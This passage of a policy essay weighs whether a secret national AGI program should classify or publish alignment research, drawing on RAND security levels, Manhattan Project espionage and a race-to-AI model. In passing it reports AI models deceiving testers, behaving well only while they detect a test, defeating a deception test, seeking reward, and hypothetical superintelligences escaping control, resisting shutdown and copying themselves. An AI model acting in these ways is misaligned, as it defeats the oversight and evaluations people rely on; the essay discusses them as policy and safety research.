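- One team audits the project's safety practices, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each major step.
- An intelligence office follows foreign AI projects and prepares for crises. It stays apart from the teams building AGI, since those teams might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster.
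- Another group develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
- Safety teams plan how to use AI systems that can do research themselves, including limits on their authority and a list of safety problems for them to work on.

Following these rules would probably stop the project for long periods. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and says the project should wait until somebody does.

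In this design, outside experts would have power only by joining the board. Members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors have. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting them from organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and CAISI. The president would appoint them and the Senate would confirm them, as with the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. Unlike that board, this one could give binding orders. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts the new board with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which heard advice from four physicists but didn't have to follow it.

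A university researcher would still have no way to read a safety case. The closest thing to public reporting would be the work of an inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from within. If the project were a defense contract, the Defense Department's inspector general might cover it. That office sends its findings to Congress twice a year and then to the public within 60 days. Officials can remove anything that might threaten national security. They would probably remove any detailed account of how a model had deceived its testers, which alignment researchers elsewhere would want most.

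The design is also hard to combine with compartmentalization. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate team for each approach to alignment, with regular meetings to compare results and frequent exchanges between the safety teams, auditors and risk estimators, while Aschenbrenner wants rigid barriers between groups. A project could clear all the safety staff for everything, but the barriers are meant to prevent any one person from knowing that many secrets.

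### Who could release results, and what other countries would get

The proposals contain little about publishing alignment findings. The table gives the most likely reading where a proposal doesn't name anyone. The commission called for a program but didn't settle any of these questions.

| Proposal | Who would hold the findings | Who could release them | What other countries would get |
|---|---|---|---|
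| Aschenbrenner | Cleared project staff and the government | Presumably the government | Close allies join the project; others get peaceful uses of AI |
| Harris and Harris | Researchers, project leaders and overseers | Presumably project leaders | A share of the benefits for allies |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Technical teams, the board, auditors, risk monitors and senior officials | Presumably senior officials; the inspector general could publish edited reports | Joint work on verification; a warning to China if the project pauses for safety |

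Aschenbrenner bases his plan for allies on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members might join, and he expects them to coordinate closely on safety. Members could therefore share alignment findings with each other. Countries outside the alliance would promise to accept safety rules for the AI they used and not to build superintelligence. In return, the alliance would share some of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and promise not to use it to attack them.

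He doesn't assume that everyone would accept. The project would need tools to shut down superintelligent systems that escaped from "others' uncareful projects". His chapter on the project doesn't consider giving those developers the methods that might prevent an escape.

Harris and Harris want American intelligence agencies to learn more about Chinese alignment research, so that the United States can prepare for a Chinese system that nobody controls. They dismiss cooperation with China or Russia for now, reporting that no national security professional they spoke to took it seriously. But they support developing chips that could enforce an agreement without either side having to trust the other.

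Hastings-Woodhouse is the most willing to tell a rival about danger, proposing that if the American project stopped because of a catastrophic risk, it should tell China why, ideally with evidence China could check, and seek a treaty. Someone would have to approve the release of that evidence during a crisis, and the paper leaves the diplomacy to senior policymakers rather than the technical board. Members of the verification group would need less strict clearances than the main project's, so they could also work with foreign scientists. Hastings-Woodhouse points to 1988, when American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions. Similar work on detecting forbidden training runs wouldn't help anyone align a model, though.

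Harris and Harris also see signs of a national effort in China. They cite a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure that China announced in January 2025, and reports about the AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reportedly took some employees' passports because they might know state secrets, and officials reportedly told would-be investors to go through a provincial Communist Party committee first. These reports suggest that the Chinese state is tightening its hold on a private company, but they aren't a published plan for a secret national program. DeepSeek had meanwhile released details of three techniques that made its models much cheaper to train.

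### Whether the Manhattan Project is a good guide

The Manhattan Project belonged to the government. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that private companies now have most of the people, intellectual property and investment in AI. Critics made a similar complaint about the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration program that combines the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies. A commentary in the South China Morning Post describes the government as a tenant in this arrangement, whereas in the 1940s it was the owner. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* adds that the terms on which private partners could profit were still undecided.

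The government could classify the Manhattan Project's findings because it controlled the whole project, but a company in a partnership with the government could still publish any alignment method that its contract didn't cover.

Aschenbrenner also says that some kind of government project is inevitable, but that doesn't follow from AI's military importance. Every army depends on electricity, steel and computing, but no government took over those industries to keep them secret. Governments bought what they needed and guarded the designs of particular weapons. AI could be handled the same way if turning a general model into a weapon takes a lot of secret data and engineering. Companies could then continue to publish most alignment research, while the government classified tests of its own military versions. If the general model is already the weapon, Aschenbrenner's case for guarding it is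 much stronger. So far, the companies remain in charge. In September 2026, Gibbons still described their chief executives as the people who decide when to release powerful models.

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much power. That weakens the case for copying nuclear command. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Moving AI from a chief executive's control to the president's wouldn't by itself create more checks. Gibbons also points out that much of the danger from AI comes after a company releases a model, when people find harmful uses for it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent stage. A secret project could avoid this danger by never releasing its models, but its reviewers would then lack the record of public use that reassured METR.

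Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2022). His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this kind of mistake as the reason for a separate intelligence office. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy also suppressed the objections of scientists who had doubts about the bomb. Aschenbrenner agrees that the secrecy went too far in at least one respect, because neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about the project. He would have the Senate confirm the new project's main officials.

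Another objection is that rivals would try to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that countries will sabotage each other's attempts to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and will escalate if the early sabotage fails. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Harris and Harris accept much of this, and say that a project would need so much energy that it would be impossible to hide. China would therefore know that the project existed but not how safe it was. If the alignment work was also secret, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe American assurances that the system was under control.

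*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he gives too little thought to a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. He does allow for delays, but only if the United States is far enough ahead and its leaders choose to use the time. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could force those leaders to stop. Without something like it, the officials who had promised to win the race would also decide how much of the lead to use for alignment.

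## The case for secrecy: what it would protect and whether it would hold

Classifying alignment research slows it down and shuts people out, so a government would want some benefit in return. Supporters of secrecy can argue that publication helps rivals or attackers in several ways. A safety technique may also make models more useful, and the paper describing it may reveal how a country's best model works. Publishing a test can make it useless, and a report on a safeguard's weakness may help someone bypass the safeguard. Few papers carry all of these risks, so the case for secrecy varies greatly from one result to the next.

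### Safety techniques that make models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give it as an example of safety work that also improves performance. It improves performance because a language model that has completed only its first stage of training just predicts how a text is likely to continue. If someone asks such a model a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because its training data includes lists of questions.

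Developers use people's comparisons of the model's answers to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers the way people would. If one answer scores d points more than another, then under the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent for a one-point gap and 88 percent for a two-point gap. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

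Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare them. The formula doesn't include safety, and people prefer answers that are correct and to the point as well as harmless. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. A government couldn't have published the part that makes models safer and kept the rest secret, because the same technique does both.

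*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the ideas behind AI, considers what a rival would have gained by stealing the technique before anyone published it. The rival could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though it wouldn't have had a finished model.

A rival state that read about a new alignment technique would probably still have to do much of the engineering needed to use it, unless it stole that too. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind described reinforcement learning from human feedback in a joint paper in 2017. Google had the idea from the start, but OpenAI was the first to build a hugely popular chatbot with it, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Turning the idea into a product took years of engineering.

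Some people in the field would hold back far more than training techniques. They argue that alignment is harder than capabilities research and needs more years of work in which each discovery builds on the last. A paper that speeds up both kinds of research therefore leaves less time to finish the slower one. On this view, even studies of how models work internally should stay private, although that would make it harder for alignment researchers to learn from each other. This argument is awkward for a national AI program, because the program would use the same findings to speed up its own models and secrecy would slow down only everyone else.

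### Clues to how a model works

A safety paper has to include some information about the model studied, and readers may want to know what data it was trained on, how training proceeded and how its parts fit together (its architecture). A competitor might value those details more than the safety result. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that even when those details are withheld, outsiders can sometimes work out part of a model's architecture from its benchmark scores, answers or response speed.

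Safety cases are especially revealing, because an argument that a model is safe may have to cover the model's training, monitoring and security. But authors can often leave out the sensitive parts. The passages that Anthropic cut from its public sabotage report, for example, had little bearing on METR's conclusions. The study of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 also didn't include enough detail for readers to rebuild the model.

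Publishing a general research tool would give away less than publishing what a program had found with it inside a secret model. Anthropic's method for turning activations into sentences, for example, works on open models, whose weights anyone can already inspect.

### Tests that stop working

A test is useful only if the model hasn't already learned the answers. Developers train models on a large amount of internet text, so a published question can easily end up in the training data. Bucknall and colleagues note that this overlap inflates scores. Developers also work hard to improve their results on well-known tests. This may be good if a test measures safety and the improvement is real, but it may also produce a model that does well on the test and no better elsewhere.

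A model that detects an alignment test may behave well only while the test lasts. Publishing test scenarios probably makes them easier to detect, so anyone who wants to know how a model behaves when it does not detect a test has good reason to keep some scenarios private.

Testing methods can also improve models. To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators try to get the best performance they can from it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an early technique that greatly improved results on many tasks and that developers later built into some of their products. A precise measure of a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to develop that ability, by showing whether each change had worked.

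These are reasons to protect questions, scenarios and some techniques. They don't justify hiding a whole test, since an evaluator can explain what the test measures and report the results without releasing the questions. Many evaluators already do this without a classification system. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private while the test runs. The classified benchmarks that the US government ordered in 2026 go further by making secrecy a legal requirement.

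### Reports of weaknesses

A report on how a safeguard fails is useful both to the people who repair it and to anyone who wants to get around it. How much it helps an attacker depends on the level of detail. Knowing that a model sometimes deceives its testers gives an attacker little advantage, but knowing a reliable way to make it ignore its instructions might give them a significant one.

The value of secrecy also depends on whether the flaw has been fixed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair every copy at once, after which a report of the flaw is mostly of historical interest. If the model's weights are public, people may keep using flawed copies for years. Other developers may also have the same problem, as UK AISI found with the failure of Claude Mythos 5. Publishing it exposes every developer that hasn't fixed it, but keeping it secret may leave some of them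 unaware that they need to.

The need for secrecy is greatest when an army or intelligence agency depends on an AI model. A foreign government that learned of a flaw might wait for a crisis to exploit it, and the army or agency might not be able to replace the model quickly. A national AI program would probably have many such users, so it would have more unfixed weaknesses worth hiding than a company whose model mostly helps people write emails and software.

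### What secrecy gains for each kind of result

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers from universities and policy institutes, asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals such as the United States and China could do together. They looked for four risks:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It might expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
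- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They then assessed these risks in four areas of research. Verification covers methods for checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written standards and good practices, including common rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how they behave.

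Protocols carried the least risk, rated minimal on all four counts, because they mostly record common knowledge. Verification was nearly as safe. It seldom improves a model, but inspectors might see sensitive equipment in a data center, and a partner might build in a secret way to cheat. Evaluations carried a moderate risk of exposing national secrets, especially in tests of weapons or hacking. Infrastructure carried the most risk, with a moderate risk of both exposure and deliberate harm, since a partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with them.

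Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but didn't advise against cooperating in the others. They rated the risks in every area as moderate or lower. These are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and the paper doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits of cooperation.

Publishing also differs from cooperating. A foreign laboratory can't plant a flaw in an American system by reading a paper, so most of the fourth risk disappears. But anyone can read a paper, including criminals, while partners in a joint project can agree on who sees what. Bucknall and colleagues didn't rate training methods or tools for looking inside models. Applying their questions to the publication of the main kinds of alignment result gives roughly the following answers.

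| Kind of result | What others could gain from it | What secrecy gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | A way to make all their later models more useful | Potentially a lot, until someone else finds the method |
| Tools for looking inside models | Ideas for improving models, and sometimes details of the model studied | Little for a general tool, more for findings about a secret model |
| Tests | Questions to train on, and ways to get more out of a model | A lot for the questions, little for the general approach |
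| Reports of failures | A way around a safeguard | A lot until developers fix the problem, then little |
| Safety cases | Details of training, monitoring and security | Something for the details, little for the argument itself |

The case for secrecy is strongest for training methods, though withholding one may also leave a rival's models less safe. For other results, most of the benefit comes from withholding certain details or delaying publication until a flaw is fixed. Classifying everything the program's alignment staff wrote would therefore hide a lot of material for very little gain.

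### Whether the weights would stay secret

Keeping a model's faults secret depends on keeping its weights secure. A rival that stole the weights could run its own tests for weaknesses and study the effects of the program's training. Classifying the program's reports on that model would then achieve much less.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The levels are based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

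| Security level | Attack it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
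| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A national AI program would be an obvious target for the last kind of attack. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible". Level 5 requires eight independent layers of security. Except where the model is in use, the weights must also be stored on a network with no outside connection. RAND also thought that ordinary security products and practices couldn't protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state.

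The experts disagreed most about these higher levels. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's overall judgment therefore summarizes quite divided opinions, and governments keep much of the evidence on the subject secret.

In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first version of a standard for data centers that need level 5 protection. The standard gives builders a target, but it doesn't show that anyone has met it. RAND expected that reaching level 5 would probably take help from national security agencies, which a state program would get more easily than a company.

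The strictest rules might apply only to small groups of staff. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to a full set of weights. But he also said there was no reliable way to prevent people from extracting sensitive information from a model connected to the internet. A program that wanted its model to be widely useful would have to accept some of that risk.

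### Whether the ideas would stay secret

Someone has to copy a model's weights to steal them, and the files for a frontier model are so large that a program can limit how fast data leaves its computers and watch for unusual transfers. An idea is harder to protect this way because it can leave in an engineer's head. RAND made this comparison in 2024 to explain why it had concentrated on weights, noting that a model's architecture takes up far less space and that many more people need to know about it.

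Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to extend the five levels to ideas. They drew on 20 experts, half of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 ways secrets could get out. Some are familiar from computer security, like stealing passwords. Others matter mainly because ideas are easy to communicate, like reading a screen over someone's shoulder, questioning a former employee or getting a researcher to talk at a conference. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident.

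Participants in the workshop said that some of the most valuable discoveries in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An alignment technique could also be brief enough to leak this way. For example, one technique is to ask people which answer they prefer, train a model to predict their choices, and use its predictions as a reward. That summary leaves out a great deal, but a competent laboratory would have known what to try from it.

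RAND's main answer is to divide the work into compartments. The report describes an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. With ordinary good security, she might get some of the other team's material directly. At level 3, she receives an edited summary that leaves out the recipe, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the other team. Her request goes through administrators, two people prepare the summary in a secure area, and a security officer checks it before someone delivers it by hand.

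Level 5 may also require researchers to live on site and give up most travel. They couldn't work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. These restrictions would affect many more people than Nevo's strict rules for weights, since almost everyone who does research has ideas worth protecting. Even with these restrictions, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that isolating ideas completely is extremely difficult and "possibly even infeasible".

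AI tools create new ways around the compartments. A coding assistant that can read all of a laboratory's code might show one team another team's work without either team intending it. A program could give each compartment its own assistant, though this would be less convenient. It would have to do the same for any AI agents that carried out research.

A rival might learn a classified finding without spying, because other researchers can discover it independently and the rival can look for it in the large open literature on alignment. Independent discovery is most likely for general methods that people can develop on openly available models, and less likely for facts about the program's own model, which outsiders can't examine. Secrecy would therefore work best for findings about a particular secret model and worst for broadly useful training methods, even though the case for keeping those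 methods secret is strongest.

A stolen or published idea does little for someone who can't use it, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief also needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. This reduces the risk from a small criminal group much more than the risk from China, which has all three.

### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project tried hard to keep its ideas secret. Its main weapons laboratory opened in 1943 at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Scientists lived on the site with their families, officials monitored their contact with the outside world, and most people weren't supposed to discuss their work even at home. The FBI checked the backgrounds of staff.

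Soviet intelligence got the design of the atomic bomb despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, came to the United States with the British scientific mission and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. Late that year Ted Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, offered to spy for the Soviet Union. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, about six weeks before its first test on July 16.

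The bomb design that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction began. Theodore Hall also supplied information about it, which helped convince the Soviets that Fuchs's description wasn't an American trick. The design was especially valuable to them because the United States and Britain had bought up much of the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union would have struggled to make enough enriched uranium for a simpler bomb, but its poorer ore was good enough for producing plutonium. The stolen design therefore partly made up for the shortage of good ore. An AI program that relied on denying computer chips to its rivals would have a similar reason to guard methods that get more out of a limited supply of chips.

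The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American one, on August 29, 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so espionage saved them about two or three years. Soviet physicists were already very good, which is also why they could use what the spies sent.

Michael Gordin, another historian, is less sure that spying saved time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out that Soviet scientists painstakingly checked the stolen information before relying on it, though he thinks the information removed a lot of uncertainty. Nobody can confirm Holloway's figure, because it is an expert's estimate of something that didn't happen, but checking a working design is presumably quicker than inventing one.

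The Soviet bomb project learned from a public US report as well as from spies. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project. The report left out many technical details, but Soviet planners used it as a general guide to the work ahead. They could also guess from its omissions that certain approaches might not be worth trying. An edited safety report could reveal something in the same way, if readers knew enough to notice what was missing.

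The spies made up well under 1 in 1,000 of the Manhattan Project's staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said that its security had focused on careless leaks rather than disloyalty. He had also worried that Congress would discover how much he was spending. A modern program could do better at looking for spies, but it would have the same difficulty choosing staff, because rejecting everyone whose loyalty was in doubt might mean losing some of the best researchers.

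American and British codebreakers identified both men from Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and went to prison. Hall didn't confess, and the government never charged him because it didn't want to reveal that it could read the cables. After the cables became public in 1995, Hall defended himself by suggesting that an American monopoly on the bomb might have led to nuclear war. An alignment researcher who believed that a rival's unsafe AI threatened everyone could justify leaking a secret safety technique in much the same way. Money and nationalism are more obvious motives for spying on an AI program, but an employee acting on conscience might be harder to spot.

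### Whether a delay of months would be enough

Supporters of secrecy can accept all of this and still argue that a secret only has to last as long as it's useful. If the United States would use a short lead to make its AI safe, delaying a rival by six months might be worthwhile even if the information eventually leaked.

The Soviet case gives this reply some support. The two or three years in question included the start of the Korean War. Before he had the bomb, Stalin turned down a North Korean request to support an invasion of the South, but he agreed in 1950. In *Spies* (2009), the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr and the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev say they think he changed his mind partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to keep the Americans out. If so, even a short delay in the Soviet bomb might have postponed the war or even prevented it.

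A lead of a few months can make a measurable difference in AI. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival six months behind on every such improvement would need about 1.7 times as much computing power to match the leader, which would be difficult for a country short of chips. But only some of this progress in algorithms comes from alignment research, so keeping one alignment paper secret would usually gain far less.

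Secrecy would also slow the program's own research, and that delay has to be subtracted from the delay it causes rivals. Aschenbrenner would accept research at 90 percent of its normal speed, which over two years would lose about 2.4 months of work. If secrecy set a rival back by six months over the same period, the program would gain 3.6 months, but if it set the rival back by only two months, publishing would have been better. This calculation counts all research equally, so the case for secrecy would be weaker if security rules slowed alignment work the most.

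A short delay is most clearly worthwhile for a weakness that developers are about to repair, or for test questions that an evaluator plans to replace. It is much harder to predict how long a training method would be worth keeping secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some ideas give their owner an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Officials would often have to decide before they knew how long the advantage would last.

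If the program needs only months, though, its secrets should expire after months rather than the default ten years. Officials could set a six-month limit on an alignment finding and renew it if there was a good reason, but nuclear history suggests they might not. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy, warns other fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".

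## The case against: rival developers left without safety methods

A national program may hurt itself by withholding methods that keep AI systems under their developers' control, because a rival's accident could harm everybody. Supporters of secrecy count it as a gain whenever a rival lacks something the program knows, which makes sense for methods that make models more powerful.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what would happen if the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it classified the method, it would gain a temporary safety advantage, but its adversaries would continue using less safe methods and would be just as likely to lose control of an AI as before. If it published the method, its adversaries would become safer too, and the United States would keep its lead in capabilities. The essay describes this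 as giving up "one second of lead time" to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes.

The argument rests on three premises:

- An AI system that nobody controls can do great harm far from the country that built it.
- Rivals lack safety methods that the secret program has, and wouldn't soon find them on their own.
- Rivals would use those methods if they had them.

If any of these three claims is false, publishing does much less good. Even if all three are true, publishing may also help a rival get ahead, so the benefit has to outweigh that harm.

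### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rival teams might behave if the first premise were true. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

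A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. A team with e = 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The higher the maximum μ, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, ability can add up to two points to a team's score, while abandoning every precaution adds only one.

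Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in three situations, which differ in what the teams know about ability. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
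| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Suppose two teams with full enmity both know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2. Its AI would then succeed only about a fifth of the time, but the team would prefer that to losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, at which point the other team couldn't overtake it even by dropping all precautions. Closely matched teams therefore end up taking hardly any precautions. When each team knows only its own ability, the weak ones still cut precautions to try to win, whereas teams that know nothing have no particular reason to think they must.

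The last row of the table shows that more knowledge is not always worse. If ability counts for little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's ability are safer than teams that know only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep private knowledge secret when enmity is high or ability matters a lot, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The dangerous knowledge in their model is knowledge of how close each team is to winning. Benchmark scores and chip counts reveal this kind of information, but a paper on how to tell when a model is lying mostly doesn't.

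The model has no variable for a safety method, but it's easy to add one. Suppose both teams receive a technique that halves the delay that precautions cause. The score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect on the race as doubling μ. Two hostile teams with μ = 1 would move from the first row of the table to the second. Their risk would fall from 50 percent to zero if nobody knows the teams' abilities, and from 67 to 42 percent if everyone does. A technique that only made careless work less dangerous might do less good, or even some harm, because each team would have less to lose by hurrying.

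So a program could publish its safety methods while keeping quiet about its progress, as long as it edited its safety cases carefully.

The number of teams also affects the risk. With μ at 2, full enmity and no knowledge of abilities, the risk is zero for two teams but 60 percent for five. Merging the American companies into one national program might therefore reduce the danger, whether or not the program published anything. Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every case. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to lower enmity, and a program that withheld its safety methods would be giving up that one.

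Perfect ignorance is rare outside the model, however, because governments that don't know how far a rival has got will guess. The Manhattan Project began with a large overestimate of Germany's progress. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. The race model doesn't include war, so it probably makes ignorance look safer than it is.

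### A worked example

The race model doesn't include a choice about whether to share a safety method, so a simpler calculation helps. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the home program has a 70% chance of building the first superintelligence and, if it does, a 20% chance of losing control of it. A rival has the remaining 30% chance of being first, and without the home program's methods it would have a 40% chance of losing control. If either program loses control, the result is a catastrophe for both countries.

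Now suppose the home program publishes its methods. The rival's failure rate falls to 0.2, but its chance of being first rises to 0.35 because the methods also make its models more useful.

| Outcome | Methods kept secret | Methods shared |
|---|---|---|
| Home program first, AI under control | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 |
| Rival first, AI under control | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 |
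| Catastrophe | (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.26 | (0.65 × 0.2) + (0.35 × 0.2) = 0.20 |

Sharing makes catastrophe less likely by 0.06 and a safe victory for the rival more likely by 0.10. Whether that's a good trade depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. If catastrophe costs 1, the home program's victory costs nothing and the rival's safe victory costs r, then secrecy has an expected cost of 0.26 + 0.18r and sharing has one of 0.20 + 0.28r. Sharing is better if 0.10r is less than 0.06, which means that r has to be below 0.6. (This r is the same thing as enmity in the race model.)

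People disagree widely about r. Someone who expects a catastrophe to mean human extinction, and a Chinese victory to mean a world with more Chinese influence, would put it far below 0.6. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to mean a permanent worldwide dictatorship might put it close to 1.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues for publication, but it also gives some support to the second view. It warns that dictators have always depended on enforcers with families and moral limits, and that AI could remove this check. An alignment method might be what a dictator needs to make AI enforcers reliable. If so, publishing it would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but make the outcome worse if a rival wins and keeps control.

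The answer also depends on how much the rival's safety improves. If sharing cuts the rival's failure rate only to 0.3, perhaps because the rival adopts only the parts that make its models more useful, and everything else stays the same, the chance of catastrophe with sharing is 0.235. That is barely lower than with secrecy, and sharing is worthwhile only if r is below about 0.38. If the rival's failure rate stays above about 0.37, sharing makes catastrophe more likely, because it just helps the less careful developer win.

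A method that gave the rival no help in the race would be much easier to share. The rival's chance of being first would stay at 0.3, and sharing would be better as long as the rival's safe victory was any better than a catastrophe. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* is describing this case when it says that publishing alignment methods brings no strategic disadvantage. That claim is too strong in general, as the essay concedes. For dual-use methods, it suggests removing the details that help with capabilities and, where that is impossible, accepting a small disadvantage. In the worked example, losing five percentage points in the chance of being first was enough to lower the limit on r from 1 to 0.6.

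The example also assumes that the home program stays equally careful after it shares. This may be wrong, because in the race model a team whose lead shrinks is tempted to cut corners. If sharing raised the home program's failure rate from 0.2 to above 0.29, sharing would no longer reduce the chance of catastrophe.

### Whether the danger is shared and the methods are missing

Rendall and colleagues give the main argument for the first premise. Older arms races carried two dangers, being overtaken and starting a war. They think a race to superintelligence adds a third, that people might lose control of their future to systems far more intelligent than they are. They also think that striving to be first encourages both sides to skimp on safety. If such a system could resist being shut down and copy itself across the world's computers, it wouldn't matter much which country had built it.

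This is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. The failures so far have been much smaller, but some have reached people who had nothing to do with the developer. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, for example, an American model submitted malicious code to somebody else's software project. The incident shows that harm can cross borders easily, but it is little evidence about how likely a worldwide catastrophe is. The first premise is also weaker for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot flattering its users, because these mostly hurt the developer's own customers.

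The second premise depends partly on how far apart the countries are in AI. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, and argues that such short leads don't justify giving up safety rules. In an August 2026 letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He attributed the estimate to outside experts but didn't explain how they made it.

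If Chinese laboratories are only months behind, they will soon be building systems dangerous enough to need good safety methods. But they may also discover those methods themselves within months, in which case secrecy would do less damage to safety and bring the program less benefit.

The second premise is probably most accurate for findings that only the leader can make. Suppose a program trained a model much larger than anyone else's and discovered that a popular test for deception no longer worked, because the model had learned to defeat it. Other developers would go on trusting the test until they built a model as large, and by then it might be too late to learn from the mistake. A warning would be among the most valuable findings the program could share and among the least risky, because it would do little to help others build a more capable model. Yet a classification guide that treated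 weaknesses of the program's model as secret would cover it.

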